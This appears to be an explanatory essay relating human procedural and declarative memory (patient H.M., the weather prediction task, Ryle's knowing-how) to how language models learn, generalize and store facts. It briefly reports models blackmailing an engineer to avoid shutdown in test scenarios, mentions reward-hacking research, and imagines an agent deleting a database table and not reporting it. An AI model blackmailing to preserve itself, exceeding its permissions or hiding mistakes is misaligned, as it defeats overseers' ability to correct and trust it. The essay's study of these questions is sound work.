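# Procedural and declarative memory as a guide to how language models generalize

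## Two kinds of human memory and how a language model learns

Declarative memory is human memory for facts and events, which a person can consciously recall and state. Procedural memory is memory for skills and habits, which a person shows by doing and often cannot put into words. Psychologists and neuroscientists based this distinction largely on studies of patients with brain damage who could no longer form new memories of facts and events but could still learn skills.

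Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have borrowed the terms "procedural" and "declarative". They want to predict how a model will behave in situations its training did not cover, which may depend on whether the model has learned a fact about how it behaves or has learned to behave that way.

### The patient H.M.

Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M. until his death in 2008, had minor epileptic seizures from the age of 10 and major ones from 16. By 27 he could no longer work. On 1 September 1953 the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including part of the hippocampus. Scoville thought the removal extended about 8 cm back from the tip of each lobe, but brain scans four decades later showed that it extended a little over 5 cm. The seizures became less incapacitating,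 but H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

*Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes the memory loss of a patient, H.M., after brain surgery. When the psychologist Brenda Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. He had talked to another doctor just before entering the room, but denied that anyone had spoken to him. He once ate lunch in front of Milner and half an hour later could not name any of the food or remember eating. He scored 67 on a standard memory scale, where the average is about 100. Yet his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation, and a long series of tests found no deficit in perception, abstract thinking or reasoning.

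H.M. could still hold a little material in mind if nobody distracted him. In *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (2009), the neuroscientist Larry Squire describes how H.M. retained a three-digit number for as long as 15 minutes by rehearsing it continuously, then forgot the whole event once his attention moved elsewhere. He could repeat six digits at the first attempt but never managed seven, even after hearing the same string 25 times.

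Milner then tested whether H.M. could learn anything by practice. In an experiment she published in 1962, she asked him to trace a drawing of a five-pointed star with a double outline. He could see his hand and the star only in a mirror, which makes people move their hand the wrong way until they get used to it. He learned the skill over ten trials and kept it across three days. At the end, he did not remember having done the task before.

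His mother told Scoville and Milner that he did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting better at them. But his improvement on the star-tracing task showed that someone who forms almost no new memories of events can still get better at something with practice. Psychologists call it a dissociation when brain damage impairs one ability and spares another. It is a double dissociation if researchers also find the reverse, which here would be people who remember facts normally but cannot acquire skills.

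### Declarative memory and the rest

In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that amnesic patients learned to read words in mirror writing at a normal rate, although they remembered the practice sessions and the words poorly. Researchers had for some time treated movement as a special case and assumed that the operation had impaired all other memory. But reading is not a hand movement, so the patients had kept something broader than motor skill. Cohen and Squire proposed two classes of knowledge. Declarative knowledge consists of facts and events that a person can consciously recall. Procedural knowledge is contained in the procedures a person has acquired. It builds up gradually, and the learner can report little of it.

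Declarative memory has two parts. Episodic memory holds particular events a person has experienced, such as the first day at a school. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the meaning of a word or the capital of a country, usually with no trace of when the person learned it. For example, at 76 H.M. still had memories of his childhood, but they seemed more like facts he knew about himself, and he could not narrate one event from a specific time and place. Squire is cautious about this observation because scans from the same years showed that H.M.'s brain had deteriorated in several other ways since the early 1990s.

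The two-part division soon proved too simple, because researchers kept finding things that amnesic patients could do, some of which were not skills. One is priming, in which meeting something once makes it easier to process the next time. Squire and Wixted (2011), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M*, cite an experiment in which patients named pictures about a tenth of a second faster if they had seen them before, whether or not they recognised them. Squire and his colleagues therefore introduced the term "nondeclarative" to cover skills and habits, priming, simple conditioning, emotional learning and perceptual learning. These depend on different parts of the brain, including the basal ganglia, the cerebellum and the amygdala, and are grouped together mainly because they are not declarative. Here, procedural memory means only the skills and habits in this group.

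Squire and Wixted also describe how declarative and nondeclarative memory differ in use, which should interest anyone trying to predict behaviour. Declarative memory represents the world, so it can be true or false. It is also flexible: people can compare one memory with another and use them as a guide in different contexts. Nondeclarative memory, such as knowing how to serve in tennis, can be good or bad but not true or false. Squire and Wixted call it "dispositional", meaning that it is a readiness to respond in certain ways and is expressed through performance.

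Some researchers doubt that H.M.'s case separates procedural from declarative memory so cleanly. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, for example, points out that he received verbal instructions each time he did the drawing task and could use them while he drew.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had made a similar distinction before H.M.'s operation, without studying patients. In his November 1945 lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946), he argued against the idea that doing something intelligently means thinking of the right truths and then acting on them. In his best-known example, a clever chess player tells a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but he may still play stupidly because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot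 apply it.

Ryle argued that at some point a person must simply be able to apply what he knows. Learning one more truth, about when to use the maxims, would not be enough for the player, because he would have to apply that truth as well. If applying a truth always required knowing another, he would need an endless series of them, and nobody could ever make an intelligent move. Ryle put the difference in terms of teaching in his 1949 book: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated". Inculcating a procedure takes time, whereas imparting a truth is relatively sudden.

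Cohen and Squire explicitly appealed to Ryle when they discussed their results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. But they were making a claim about brains, whereas Ryle was making an argument about concepts that doesn't depend on how many memory systems the brain has. Ryle's distinction therefore carries over more easily to a language model, which has no hippocampus. Someone can give a model a rule, check that it can recite the rule, and then watch whether it acts accordingly.

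### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that takes in text and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. To write, the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, many billions of them in a large model. Training means adjusting these numbers. For a text made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the usual measure of error is

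L = −Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over the whole text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, it adds 0.69 to the error. If the model gave it one in a hundred, it adds 4.6. The training program works out, for each parameter, which small change would reduce the error, and changes all the parameters slightly in that direction. Then it moves on to more text.

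Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous collection of text from the web, books and computer code. The resulting base model has learned a lot of grammar and many facts, because both help it predict text. But it is not yet an assistant, and it may follow a question with four more questions, as might appear on a web page. Developers use several further methods to make it useful and to try to give it a character.

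Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The data are often demonstrations of a certain behavior, such as transcripts of conversations in which an assistant answers well. The error measure is usually the same as in pretraining, so the model learns to produce what the assistant in the transcripts produced.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying a transcript, and each response gets a score. The score may come from a person, from a second model that imitates people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The training program then changes the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely.

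Developers can also train on synthetic documents, which a language model writes to resemble ordinary pretraining material such as news articles, forum posts and short stories. These documents can contain descriptions of how a model or a thing behaves instead of demonstrations of the behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used many kinds of documents on Anthropic's Claude models, including fiction and texts that directly discuss who Claude is. They trained a base model on the documents, then on a small, general set of chat transcripts so that it could hold a conversation.

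All of these methods change the model's parameters, which researchers call in-weight learning. A model can also learn from its prompt, which is the text it is given when it is used, including the user's messages and any standing instructions from the company that runs the service. It can pick up a new word or rule from the prompt and use it straight away, without any change to its parameters. This is called in-context learning.

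### Why untrained situations matter

A trained disposition is a tendency, learned in training, to act in a certain way across situations. Developers cannot write an example for every situation a model will meet, so they depend on the tendency carrying over to cases that are out of distribution, meaning unlike the training examples. If it doesn't carry over, a system that only chats may give a bad answer. But many models now also work as agents that send emails, run programs and change files, often with nobody watching each step.

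Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In fictional test scenarios, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think a gap in training was largely responsible in Claude's case. The vast majority of the data meant to make Claude 4 behave well consisted of ordinary chats without tool use, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent.

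One remedy for a failed test is to train the model on similar cases. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using invented dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Such a model is in one respect harder to deal with than one that fails openly, because the test no longer reveals the problem.

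### A model that should admit its mistakes

Suppose a company wants its model to admit its own mistakes. If the model skips a row when adding up a user's expenses and later has the information to notice, it should say so without waiting for the user to find out. The company builds three models, each using a different method to try to produce this behaviour.

The prompted model has had no special training. Its standing instructions contain a sentence telling it to point out any mistake it notices in its own work.

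The document-trained model has no such sentence in its prompt. Instead, the company has trained it on thousands of synthetic documents, perhaps magazine profiles or customer reviews, which say that the model admits its mistakes but never show it doing so.

The demonstration-trained model is fine-tuned on thousands of chats in which an assistant makes a mistake, notices it and admits it. The data include no descriptions of this behavior.

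All three models might do well with the expenses. A more revealing test would have each model work alone overnight on a company's database, delete a table it should have kept, and then write the morning report. Any of them might report the deletion, but each could fail to for a different reason. The prompted model would still have its instruction, but hours of other text would separate it from the report. The document-trained model may resemble Ryle's stupid chess player, able to tell anyone who asks that it admits its mistakes but unable to recognise that it should admit one now. The demonstration-trained model may have learned only to apologise to users in a chat.

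Developers already face versions of this choice. Researchers at Anthropic have trained models on documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by violating the intent of a request. One set of documents describes a Claude that never does this, another describes a Claude that often does, and neither set contains a demonstration. If the training changes what the model does, the model is using out-of-context reasoning, which means it draws on facts that it learned in training and that are absent from the prompt, without writing out the steps. There is also some evidence that how a model is given a fact matters. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply models hold implanted facts and found that synthetic documents often produced what they count as genuine belief, while prompting did not. It is less clear whether the effects of such documents survive the rest of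 a model's training, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed.

The match between the three models and the human cases is so far only a guess from appearances. The documents look like declarative memory, the demonstrations look like procedural memory, and the prompt is a little like the number that H.M. kept in mind by repeating it. But documents and demonstrations change the same parameters, usually by the same rule, and nobody has shown in advance that a model stores them separately, as a brain seems to. The analogy is useful only if it helps the company predict something about the morning report before the model writes it. For each borrowed distinction, we therefore need to ask which human finding would predict how these three models differ.

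## What the declarative–procedural distinction claims about people, and where it is disputed

When psychologists call a memory procedural, they usually imply that it differs from declarative memory in five ways. It is a memory of a skill or habit, not of a fact or event. The person cannot consciously recall it, needed many repetitions to acquire it, and can use it only in conditions much like those of practice. It depends on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, whereas declarative memory depends on the hippocampus and the areas around it.

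Any of these claims could be true without the others. A person might learn a habit from a single experience, or know a fact and be unable to apply it outside the classroom. The distinction helps with prediction only if the claims tend to be true together, because then a researcher who has checked one can infer the rest. Suppose the company with three models finds that its document-trained model can state that it admits mistakes. If knowledge that can be stated can usually also be used flexibly, this is evidence that the model will admit mistakes in the morning report. If the two don't reliably go together even in people, the company can infer very little from what the model states.

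Researchers disagree about which of the five claims defines the distinction. Squire's scientific autobiography, *Larry R. Squire* (2020), treats conscious awareness as the key. Reber (2013) instead defines nondeclarative memory as memory that does not depend on the medial temporal lobe, the region Scoville removed from H.M. Under Squire's definition, researchers could discover a declarative memory that does not depend on this region, but Reber's definition rules this out because any such memory would count as nondeclarative.

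### The weather prediction task

The best-known evidence that the claims go together comes from a guessing game. The participant sees one, two or three of four tarot cards and predicts rain or sunshine, and the computer then shows the right answer. The cards make 14 combinations. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* describes the original version, in which the two best cards are right 75% of the time and the other two 57%. The same combination may therefore be followed by sunshine on one trial and rain on the next, so remembering what happened last time can mislead. It is more useful to have a rough sense, built up over many trials, of which weather is more likely with each combination.

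Researchers score a prediction as correct if it matches the more common outcome for that combination, even if the weather on that trial was different. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect play gives 100%. *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia* (Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, 1994) tested amnesic patients and healthy people on three versions of the game. Both groups improved from 50% to about 65%, at the same rate.

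Two years later, Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*, added patients who had Parkinson's disease but not dementia. Parkinson's damages the neostriatum, part of the basal ganglia. The amnesic patients again learned the weather-prediction game normally, but on a questionnaire afterwards they remembered very little about the training session (recounted in Shohamy, 2004). The Parkinson's patients remembered the session well but did not learn the game.

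This is a double dissociation. The Parkinson's patients remembered the session but failed at the game, which is evidence against the idea that remembering is simply the harder task and so the first to suffer from any brain damage. The amnesic patients' results alone could not have ruled that idea out.

The game also requires no motor skill beyond pressing one of two keys. The amnesic patients acquired a tendency to expect sunshine when they saw certain cards. Knowlton, Mangels and Squire concluded that the neostriatum is needed for "nonmotor dispositions and tendencies" as well as for movement. The patients' tendency is about the closest parallel in the human evidence to a trained disposition in a language model.

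Some support also comes from healthy people. Foerde, Knowlton and Poldrack (2006), whose study Memory Key summarises, scanned people while they learned a similar card task. For one set of cards, participants also had to keep a running count of high tones. They seemed to learn that set just as well, but the striatum was active instead of the hippocampus. Later they knew less about that set and could not extrapolate from what they had learned. In this experiment, the brain system, the knowledge and the flexibility of that knowledge all changed together.

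### Problems with the weather task

The claim that amnesic patients learn the game normally is less certain than it seems, because even in the 1994 study they fell behind the healthy participants later in training. Only three of the eight patients had hippocampal damage confirmed by a brain scan. Of the other five, two had Korsakoff's disease, which damages a different region, one had a damaged thalamus, one had no visible damage and one declined a scan.

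Hopkins, Myers and colleagues (2004), in *Impaired probabilistic category learning in hypoxic subjects with hippocampal damage*, tested seven patients who had become amnesic after their brains got too little oxygen. They averaged 61.6% correct over 200 trials, against 83.8% for healthy controls. In a second game with the same structure, eight patients guessed whether a toy figure wanted vanilla or chocolate ice cream. They scored 59.8%, against 76.8% for controls. Most patients seemed to have learned the right answer for single cards or features and to be guessing whenever two or three appeared together. Healthy players used a wider range of strategies, including the best one, which uses all the cues.

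The reason the two studies disagree is unclear. Hopkins and colleagues used slightly more reliable cards, the best of which were right 80% of the time. Their participants were also about twenty years younger. Younger people tend to play better, which may have exposed a difference that the earlier study could not show. The groups were very small, and oxygen loss can cause damage that does not appear on a scan. But the simplest reading is that the hippocampus helps with this game, at least under some conditions.

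Declarative memory may even account for most of people's performance on the weather task. In *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, Price found that both healthy older adults and patients with Parkinson's did badly at this task. Only the patients did badly at a second task, which requires combining two features in a way that is hard to put into words. Price concluded that performance on the weather task depends on explicit processes, such as testing hypotheses about the cards. This would fit with Squire's remark, quoted in Franz's *Habit Leads To Learning, New VA/UCSD Study Shows* (2005), that habit learning is hard to study in people "because our declarative memory is so dominant".

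Shohamy suggests that the striatum might instead matter for learning from feedback about right and wrong answers, whatever the content. The tasks that the Parkinson's patients fail tend to involve such feedback, and many of the tasks they can still do involve none. But those tasks differ in many other ways too, so the comparison does not settle whether feedback is the reason.

Different kinds of nondeclarative memory can also be impaired separately. Huntington's disease, which also damages the basal ganglia, severely impairs patients on probabilistic tasks like the weather game. Yet *Dissociations Within Nondeclarative Memory in Huntington's Disease* (1996) reports that they learned normally to tell which strings of letters followed the rules of an artificial grammar, as amnesic patients can. According to *When Alcoholism Affects Memory Functions*, Huntington's tends to impair skill learning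 and spare priming, and Alzheimer's often does the reverse. If a double dissociation always meant two memory systems, skill learning and priming would be separate systems, making at least three with declarative memory.

### Why a dissociation need not mean two systems

Some psychologists think a single memory system could produce results like these, and they have mostly focused on an experiment Knowlton and Squire published in 1993. Amnesic patients and healthy people looked at 40 patterns of dots, all distorted versions of one hidden original, and only pointed to the dot in the centre of each. The experimenters then told them the patterns formed a category and asked which of a series of new patterns belonged to it. The patients did as well as the healthy participants. But in a separate test with five unrelated patterns, the patients were much worse at recognising which ones they had seen.

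Nosofsky and Zaki (1998), in *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, explained both results with one memory store. In their model, a person stores every pattern and judges a new one by adding up its similarity to the stored ones. Similarity falls with the distance d between two patterns as e^(−cd), where c measures how sharply the person can tell patterns apart in memory. An amnesic patient uses the same store in the same way, but with a lower c.

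A simplified calculation with invented distances shows how this can look like two systems. In the recognition test, suppose that the five studied patterns all lie 3 units from one another and from any new pattern. An old pattern then has a total similarity of 1 + 4e^(−3c), and a new one has 5e^(−3c). In the category test, suppose that a member of the category lies 2.5 units from each of the 40 stored patterns and a non-member 3 units. Their totals are 40e^(−2.5c) and 40e^(−3c). Now let the person choose between two patterns in proportion to their totals:

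| | Picks the old pattern | Picks the category member |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy memory (c = 1) | 83% | 62% |
| Damaged memory (c = 0.5) | 63% | 56% |

The same damage lowers scores by 20 points on one test and 6 on the other. Researchers testing a dozen patients could easily miss a difference of 6 points and report that categorisation was normal. Zaki's 2004 analysis, which pooled more than a dozen experiments on category learning, suggests that this has happened. Healthy people did reliably better than memory-impaired patients in the pooled data, although the individual studies had often found no significant difference.

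Nosofsky and Zaki also reproduced the amnesic pattern in people with healthy brains by testing them after various delays. People may be able to do the category test without remembering the training at all. Palmeri and Flanery (1999), in *Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training*, told healthy people that patterns had flashed by too quickly to see, when none had been shown. The participants still categorised the test patterns better than chance, presumably by noticing what many of them had in common.

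Defenders of separate systems point to E.P., a profoundly amnesic patient who categorised patterns almost normally but could not recognise them better than chance. The simplified calculation cannot produce this result, because recognition falls to 50% only when c is zero, and categorisation is then at 50% too. Palmeri and Flanery would reply that E.P. could have learned the category during the test. To check this, Bozoki, Grossman and Smith gave Alzheimer's patients a similar test in 2006, with invented animals instead of dots, and compared patients who had seen training examples with patients who had not. Training still helped the patients, about as much as it helped healthy people.

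Another answer to Nosofsky and Zaki concerns the details of their model. *Journey to the Center of the Category* analyses how people's judgements change as patterns become less typical. It concludes that people often compare a new pattern with an average of the category, and that models which compare it with every stored example fit the data poorly. This counts against Nosofsky and Zaki's model but does not rule out a single store, which could also hold an average.

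The weather task is harder for single-store accounts, because lowering one number cannot easily explain why different patients fail at opposite tasks. But *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*, a thesis from the University of Manitoba, describes a single-store model that produces double as well as single dissociations when only the quality of encoding varies. Its tasks were recognising items and identifying briefly flashed items, so it does not directly explain the Parkinson's patients' results.

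A double dissociation shows only that each task depends on something the other does not, so the two tasks may still have a great deal in common. *Memory Systems, Processing Modes, and Components* describes a middle position in which memory consists of many components and each task uses its own combination of them. Similarly, if deleting some of a language model's parameters stops it from reciting a rule but not from following it, and deleting others does the reverse, the rule might still be stored mostly in parameters that both abilities share.

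### Sorting memory without consciousness

Henke (2010) disputes a different part of the distinction, the usual view that the hippocampus handles memories that people form and retrieve consciously. In *A model for memory systems based on processing modes rather than consciousness*, she cites evidence that the hippocampus also quickly links things together without consciousness, in both humans and animals. Her group later compared amnesic and healthy people and again found that the hippocampus takes part in unconscious memory, according to ZNZ News' *Role of hippocampus in unconscious memories*.

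Henke sorts memories by which of three kinds of processing the brain uses. The first quickly forms flexible associations and produces episodic memory. The second slowly forms rigid associations and produces skills, habits and conditioned responses, but also semantic memory, which people build up over repeated encounters. The third quickly registers single items and produces priming and a feeling of familiarity.

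A child who learns the capital of France through weeks of drill has a declarative memory under Squire's scheme, but Henke's scheme groups that memory with the skill of riding a bicycle because both are learned slowly. Her scheme makes it harder to call synthetic documents declarative and demonstrations procedural. A model learns from both through many small changes to its parameters, so both might belong in her slow category.

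Squire has kept consciousness as the dividing line, for example in *Conscious and Unconscious Memory Systems* (2015). Part of his case comes from experiments in which people hear a tone, receive a puff of air in the eye, and gradually learn to blink at the tone. Amnesic patients learn this normally if the tone lasts until the puff arrives, but not if a short silence separates the two. In 1998 Robert Clark and Squire found that healthy people also failed to learn the version with the silence unless they noticed that the tone predicted the puff. In this case, at least, the learning that depends on the hippocampus also depends on awareness.

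But one case where conscious access and hippocampal memory occur together doesn't rule out others where they don't. If Henke's evidence holds up, hippocampal memory is often conscious but doesn't have to be. For memories of events, her scheme largely keeps the links between learning speed, flexibility and brain system. It drops the link between learning speed and content, because some facts are learned slowly.

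### Does skill depend on knowing facts?

The philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer dispute the claim about content. In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, they argue that skills such as tennis and archery consist partly of factual knowledge. An archer, for example, must at least know that fitting an arrow to the bow is a way to start shooting. Skilled people can also get things wrong on purpose. Ryle's example was a clown who trips as clumsy people do, but deliberately and after much rehearsal. Stanley and Krakauer think this control comes from knowing what one could do, which distinguishes a skill from a reflex or sharp eyesight.

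H.M. had instructions every time he traced the star, so his progress may not be a counterexample. Stanley and Krakauer also point to a study by Shumita Roy and Norman Park (2010), who gave amnesic patients unfamiliar tools whose purpose nobody could guess by looking at them. The patients' movements improved from day to day, but only when someone explained the tools to them again each day. A person who always needs to be told what a tool is for before using it would not count as skilled with it.

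The patients did improve what Stanley and Krakauer call motor acuity. Their movements became smoother and more consistent, much as people get better with practice at judging the angle of a line. Healthy people with equal acuity would still eventually overtake the patients, because they could notice that a certain grip works better and remember to use it.

H.M. heard the same instructions each day and still did better on the third day than on the first, so the instructions may have been necessary, but they cannot explain the improvement. Instructions cannot explain improvement on the weather task either, because nobody tells the participants which cards predict rain. Stanley and Krakauer accept most of this. They agree that practice improves something other than knowledge of facts, but deny that this is the whole skill. The commentary *Knowledge and skill* finds an apparent contradiction in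 their argument, because to show that skill depends on knowledge, they first have to treat the two as separate kinds of thing.

Other researchers hold that knowledge matters mainly at the start of learning a skill. *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport* describes the traditional view that skilled performance is fast, efficient and free of conscious monitoring. Stanley and Krakauer answer that athletes do not pay less attention than novices. They also argue that a player is using what she knows when she switches from a groundstroke to a drop shot because of where her opponent is standing.

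So the evidence from amnesia supports a distinction between parts of an activity better than a distinction between whole activities. In a later interview, Krakauer similarly recommends dividing behaviour into components instead of relying on "vague blanket terms" (Kim, 2021, *Planning, knowledge, and motor skill*). Amnesia can affect even similar-looking tasks differently. Kolodny (1994), in *Memory Processes in Classification Learning*, found that amnesic patients could learn to classify dot patterns normally but were severely impaired at learning which of three Renaissance artists had painted a picture.

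To admit a mistake, a model has to detect the error, know that it should report errors, and see that the morning report is a place to do so. Demonstrations might help with one of these and documents with another.

### The five claims and their counterparts

The evidence is much stronger for some of the five claims than for others. Each claim also has its own counterpart in a language model, so the analogy can hold for one claim and fail for another.

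| Claim about people | How secure it is | Counterpart in a model |
|---|---|---|
| **Content:** facts and events are one kind of memory, skills and habits another | Fairly secure for parts of an activity, weak for whole activities such as tennis | Training on descriptions of a behaviour or on demonstrations of it |
| **Conscious access:** people can recall declarative memories but not procedural ones | The gap in amnesic patients is well established; using consciousness to define the systems is disputed | Whether the model can accurately state what it has learned, which need not involve consciousness |
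| **Speed:** declarative learning is fast and procedural learning slow | True of events and most habits, but priming can be fast and general knowledge slow | Learning from a prompt or a few examples, or through many changes to the parameters |
| **Flexibility:** people can use declarative memories in new ways | Fairly secure; Squire and Henke both link flexible memory to the hippocampus | Whether the model can use what it has learned out of distribution |
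| **Brain system:** the two kinds depend on different structures | Secure that different damage impairs different abilities; doubtful that there are only two systems | Whether different parameters hold facts and behaviours, so that removing one spares the other |

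## Whether facts and skills are stored separately in a language model

A brain with two memory systems can lose one and keep most of the other. If a language model stores facts and skills separately, researchers should be able to damage either one separately too. They can test this much more precisely on a model than on a patient, because they can set chosen parameters to zero, see what the model can no longer do, and then restore the parameters. For some models they can also search the training text, whereas nobody has a record of everything a patient has read or heard.

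### The idea that feed-forward layers hold the facts

Most language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, such as from a noun to the pronoun that refers to it. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues showed that feed-forward layers work somewhat like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the input triggers a stored output. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work. Researchers changed individual facts by editing the middle feed-forward layers, while other studies found that the upper layers matter more for arithmetic and multi-step reasoning. This difference between layers is the closest thing in a model to an anatomical division between facts and skills, although Wang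 and colleagues do not think the separation is strict.

The editing results are weaker evidence than they seem. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues argued that locating a fact in a model does not predict where editing will work. A successful edit may therefore override a fact without changing the place where it is stored.

Feed-forward layers hold more than facts. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on the output of simple algorithms, such as sorting random symbols or deleting repeated ones. They then kept either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers, reset everything else to random values, and trained the models on ordinary text or code. Keeping the attention layers helped most for pure code, while keeping the feed-forward layers helped most for English text, even though the symbols contain no facts about the world.

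In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) question whether a model has a single store of facts. A well-designed database keeps each fact in one place, so every query about it gets the same answer. The researchers asked models for the same facts in several formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small set of attention heads and feed-forward neurons whose removal would damage only that combination.

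They found such sets in all four models they examined. In one test, on countries' official languages, removing a set reduced accuracy on its own combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. Because the search was designed to find selective sets, the results don't show how many copies of a fact a model has. But they are hard to explain if a model uses a single store to answer every question.

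The order in which models learn supports the same conclusion. Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo-3 7B through its training. In 48% of cases where the model could already retrieve a fact in one format and was competent at a second format, it still could not retrieve the fact in the second.

### Tracing answers to training documents

Researchers can also ask which training documents an answer depends on. The direct way to find out would be to remove one document, train the model again and compare the answers. This would take a full training run per document, so researchers use an estimate called an influence function:

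influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is the log-probability of the answer. ∇f measures how f changes if each parameter rises slightly, and ∇L(x, θ) measures the same for the model's error on document x. The minus sign appears because training on x moves the parameters in the direction that reduces this error. H is the curvature of the error over the whole training set, or how sharply that error rises when the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to parameter changes that barely raise the error on the rest of the training data.

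A document therefore gets a high score if learning from it also makes the answer more likely. A score of 1 means that the document raised the answer's log-probability by an estimated 1, which makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million documents from the training data against 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. One factual question asked for the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple math problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points, and the models wrote out their steps.

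For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer:

| | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |

The 35B model's figure for facts may be lower only because it was asked more obscure questions, such as when a particular library opened. The data did contain some answers to the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the sample found documents with answers to individual steps, but these documents were not among the most influential.

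The influential documents for the slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope, in computer code or in mathematics. Such documents appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. To check whether this was just because the slope questions looked alike, Ruis and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning, and the correlation in influence between questions mostly disappeared.

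Ruis and colleagues call what the models took from these documents "procedural knowledge". The phrase is easy to confuse with procedural memory, which is a kind of memory in the learner, but here it describes documents that either explain a method or apply it to an example. A student who memorised the formula for a slope from one of them would have a declarative memory of it. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) uses the phrase in a similar way, for texts containing solution plans and ways of checking an answer. Giving models such texts in the prompt generally helped them more than giving them definitions, formulas and theorems, but a plan in a prompt is an instruction rather than a habit.

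The study shows that the two kinds of answer depend on different kinds of document, but not that the model stores what it learned from them in different places. It covered only a sample of the training data and counted only effects on the feed-forward parameters. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning answers might depend on rare documents outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such simple sums.

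Influence functions may also be unreliable for facts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked them by retraining much smaller models. They took facts that a model had learned from Wikipedia, such as Paris being the capital of France. They removed every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a second model on the rest. For facts that only the first model knew, the removed sentences must have mattered. Yet at most 26% of the ten sentences ranked highest by the influence functions mentioned both halves. With one of the three methods tested, about two-thirds mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France.

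The figures of 55% and 30% may therefore understate how much factual answers depend on documents that state the fact. The contrast with reasoning is more reliable because Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both. But the method might miss one kind of document more often than the other.

Retraining without the sentences also produced a result that does not depend on influence functions. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported fell by only 3.2 points, from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models were apparently getting many answers right from indirect evidence, such as which cities appear often, rather than from a stored record of each fact. Removing sentences sometimes even helped. Without the sentences about Warsaw, for example, a model could stop giving Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic and correctly choose Prague.

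### Removing the parts that few texts use

A more direct test is to remove part of a model and see which abilities suffer. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did this at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally. They chose what to remove using curvature, the H in the influence formula.

A direction in the parameters is a particular combination of changes to many of them at once. Its curvature is high if a small movement along it makes the model's error rise sharply. Some directions have very high curvature for a single memorised passage, because a slight change stops the model from reciting it. But different passages depend on different directions, so the directions that support memorised passages have low curvature when averaged over many texts. Suppose that moving along one direction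 adds 5 to the error on one memorised passage and nothing to the error on 999 other texts. The average increase is 0.005. If another direction supports something the model needs for all the texts, and moving along it adds 0.1 to the error on each, the average increase is 0.1, which is 20 times as large.

Merullo and colleagues estimated these averages from about 20 million tokens of text. They split the parameters of feed-forward layers into components and ranked them by curvature. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the highest-ranked components, which together accounted for 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They then compared the edited model with the original:

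| Task | Accuracy as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that relies on arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

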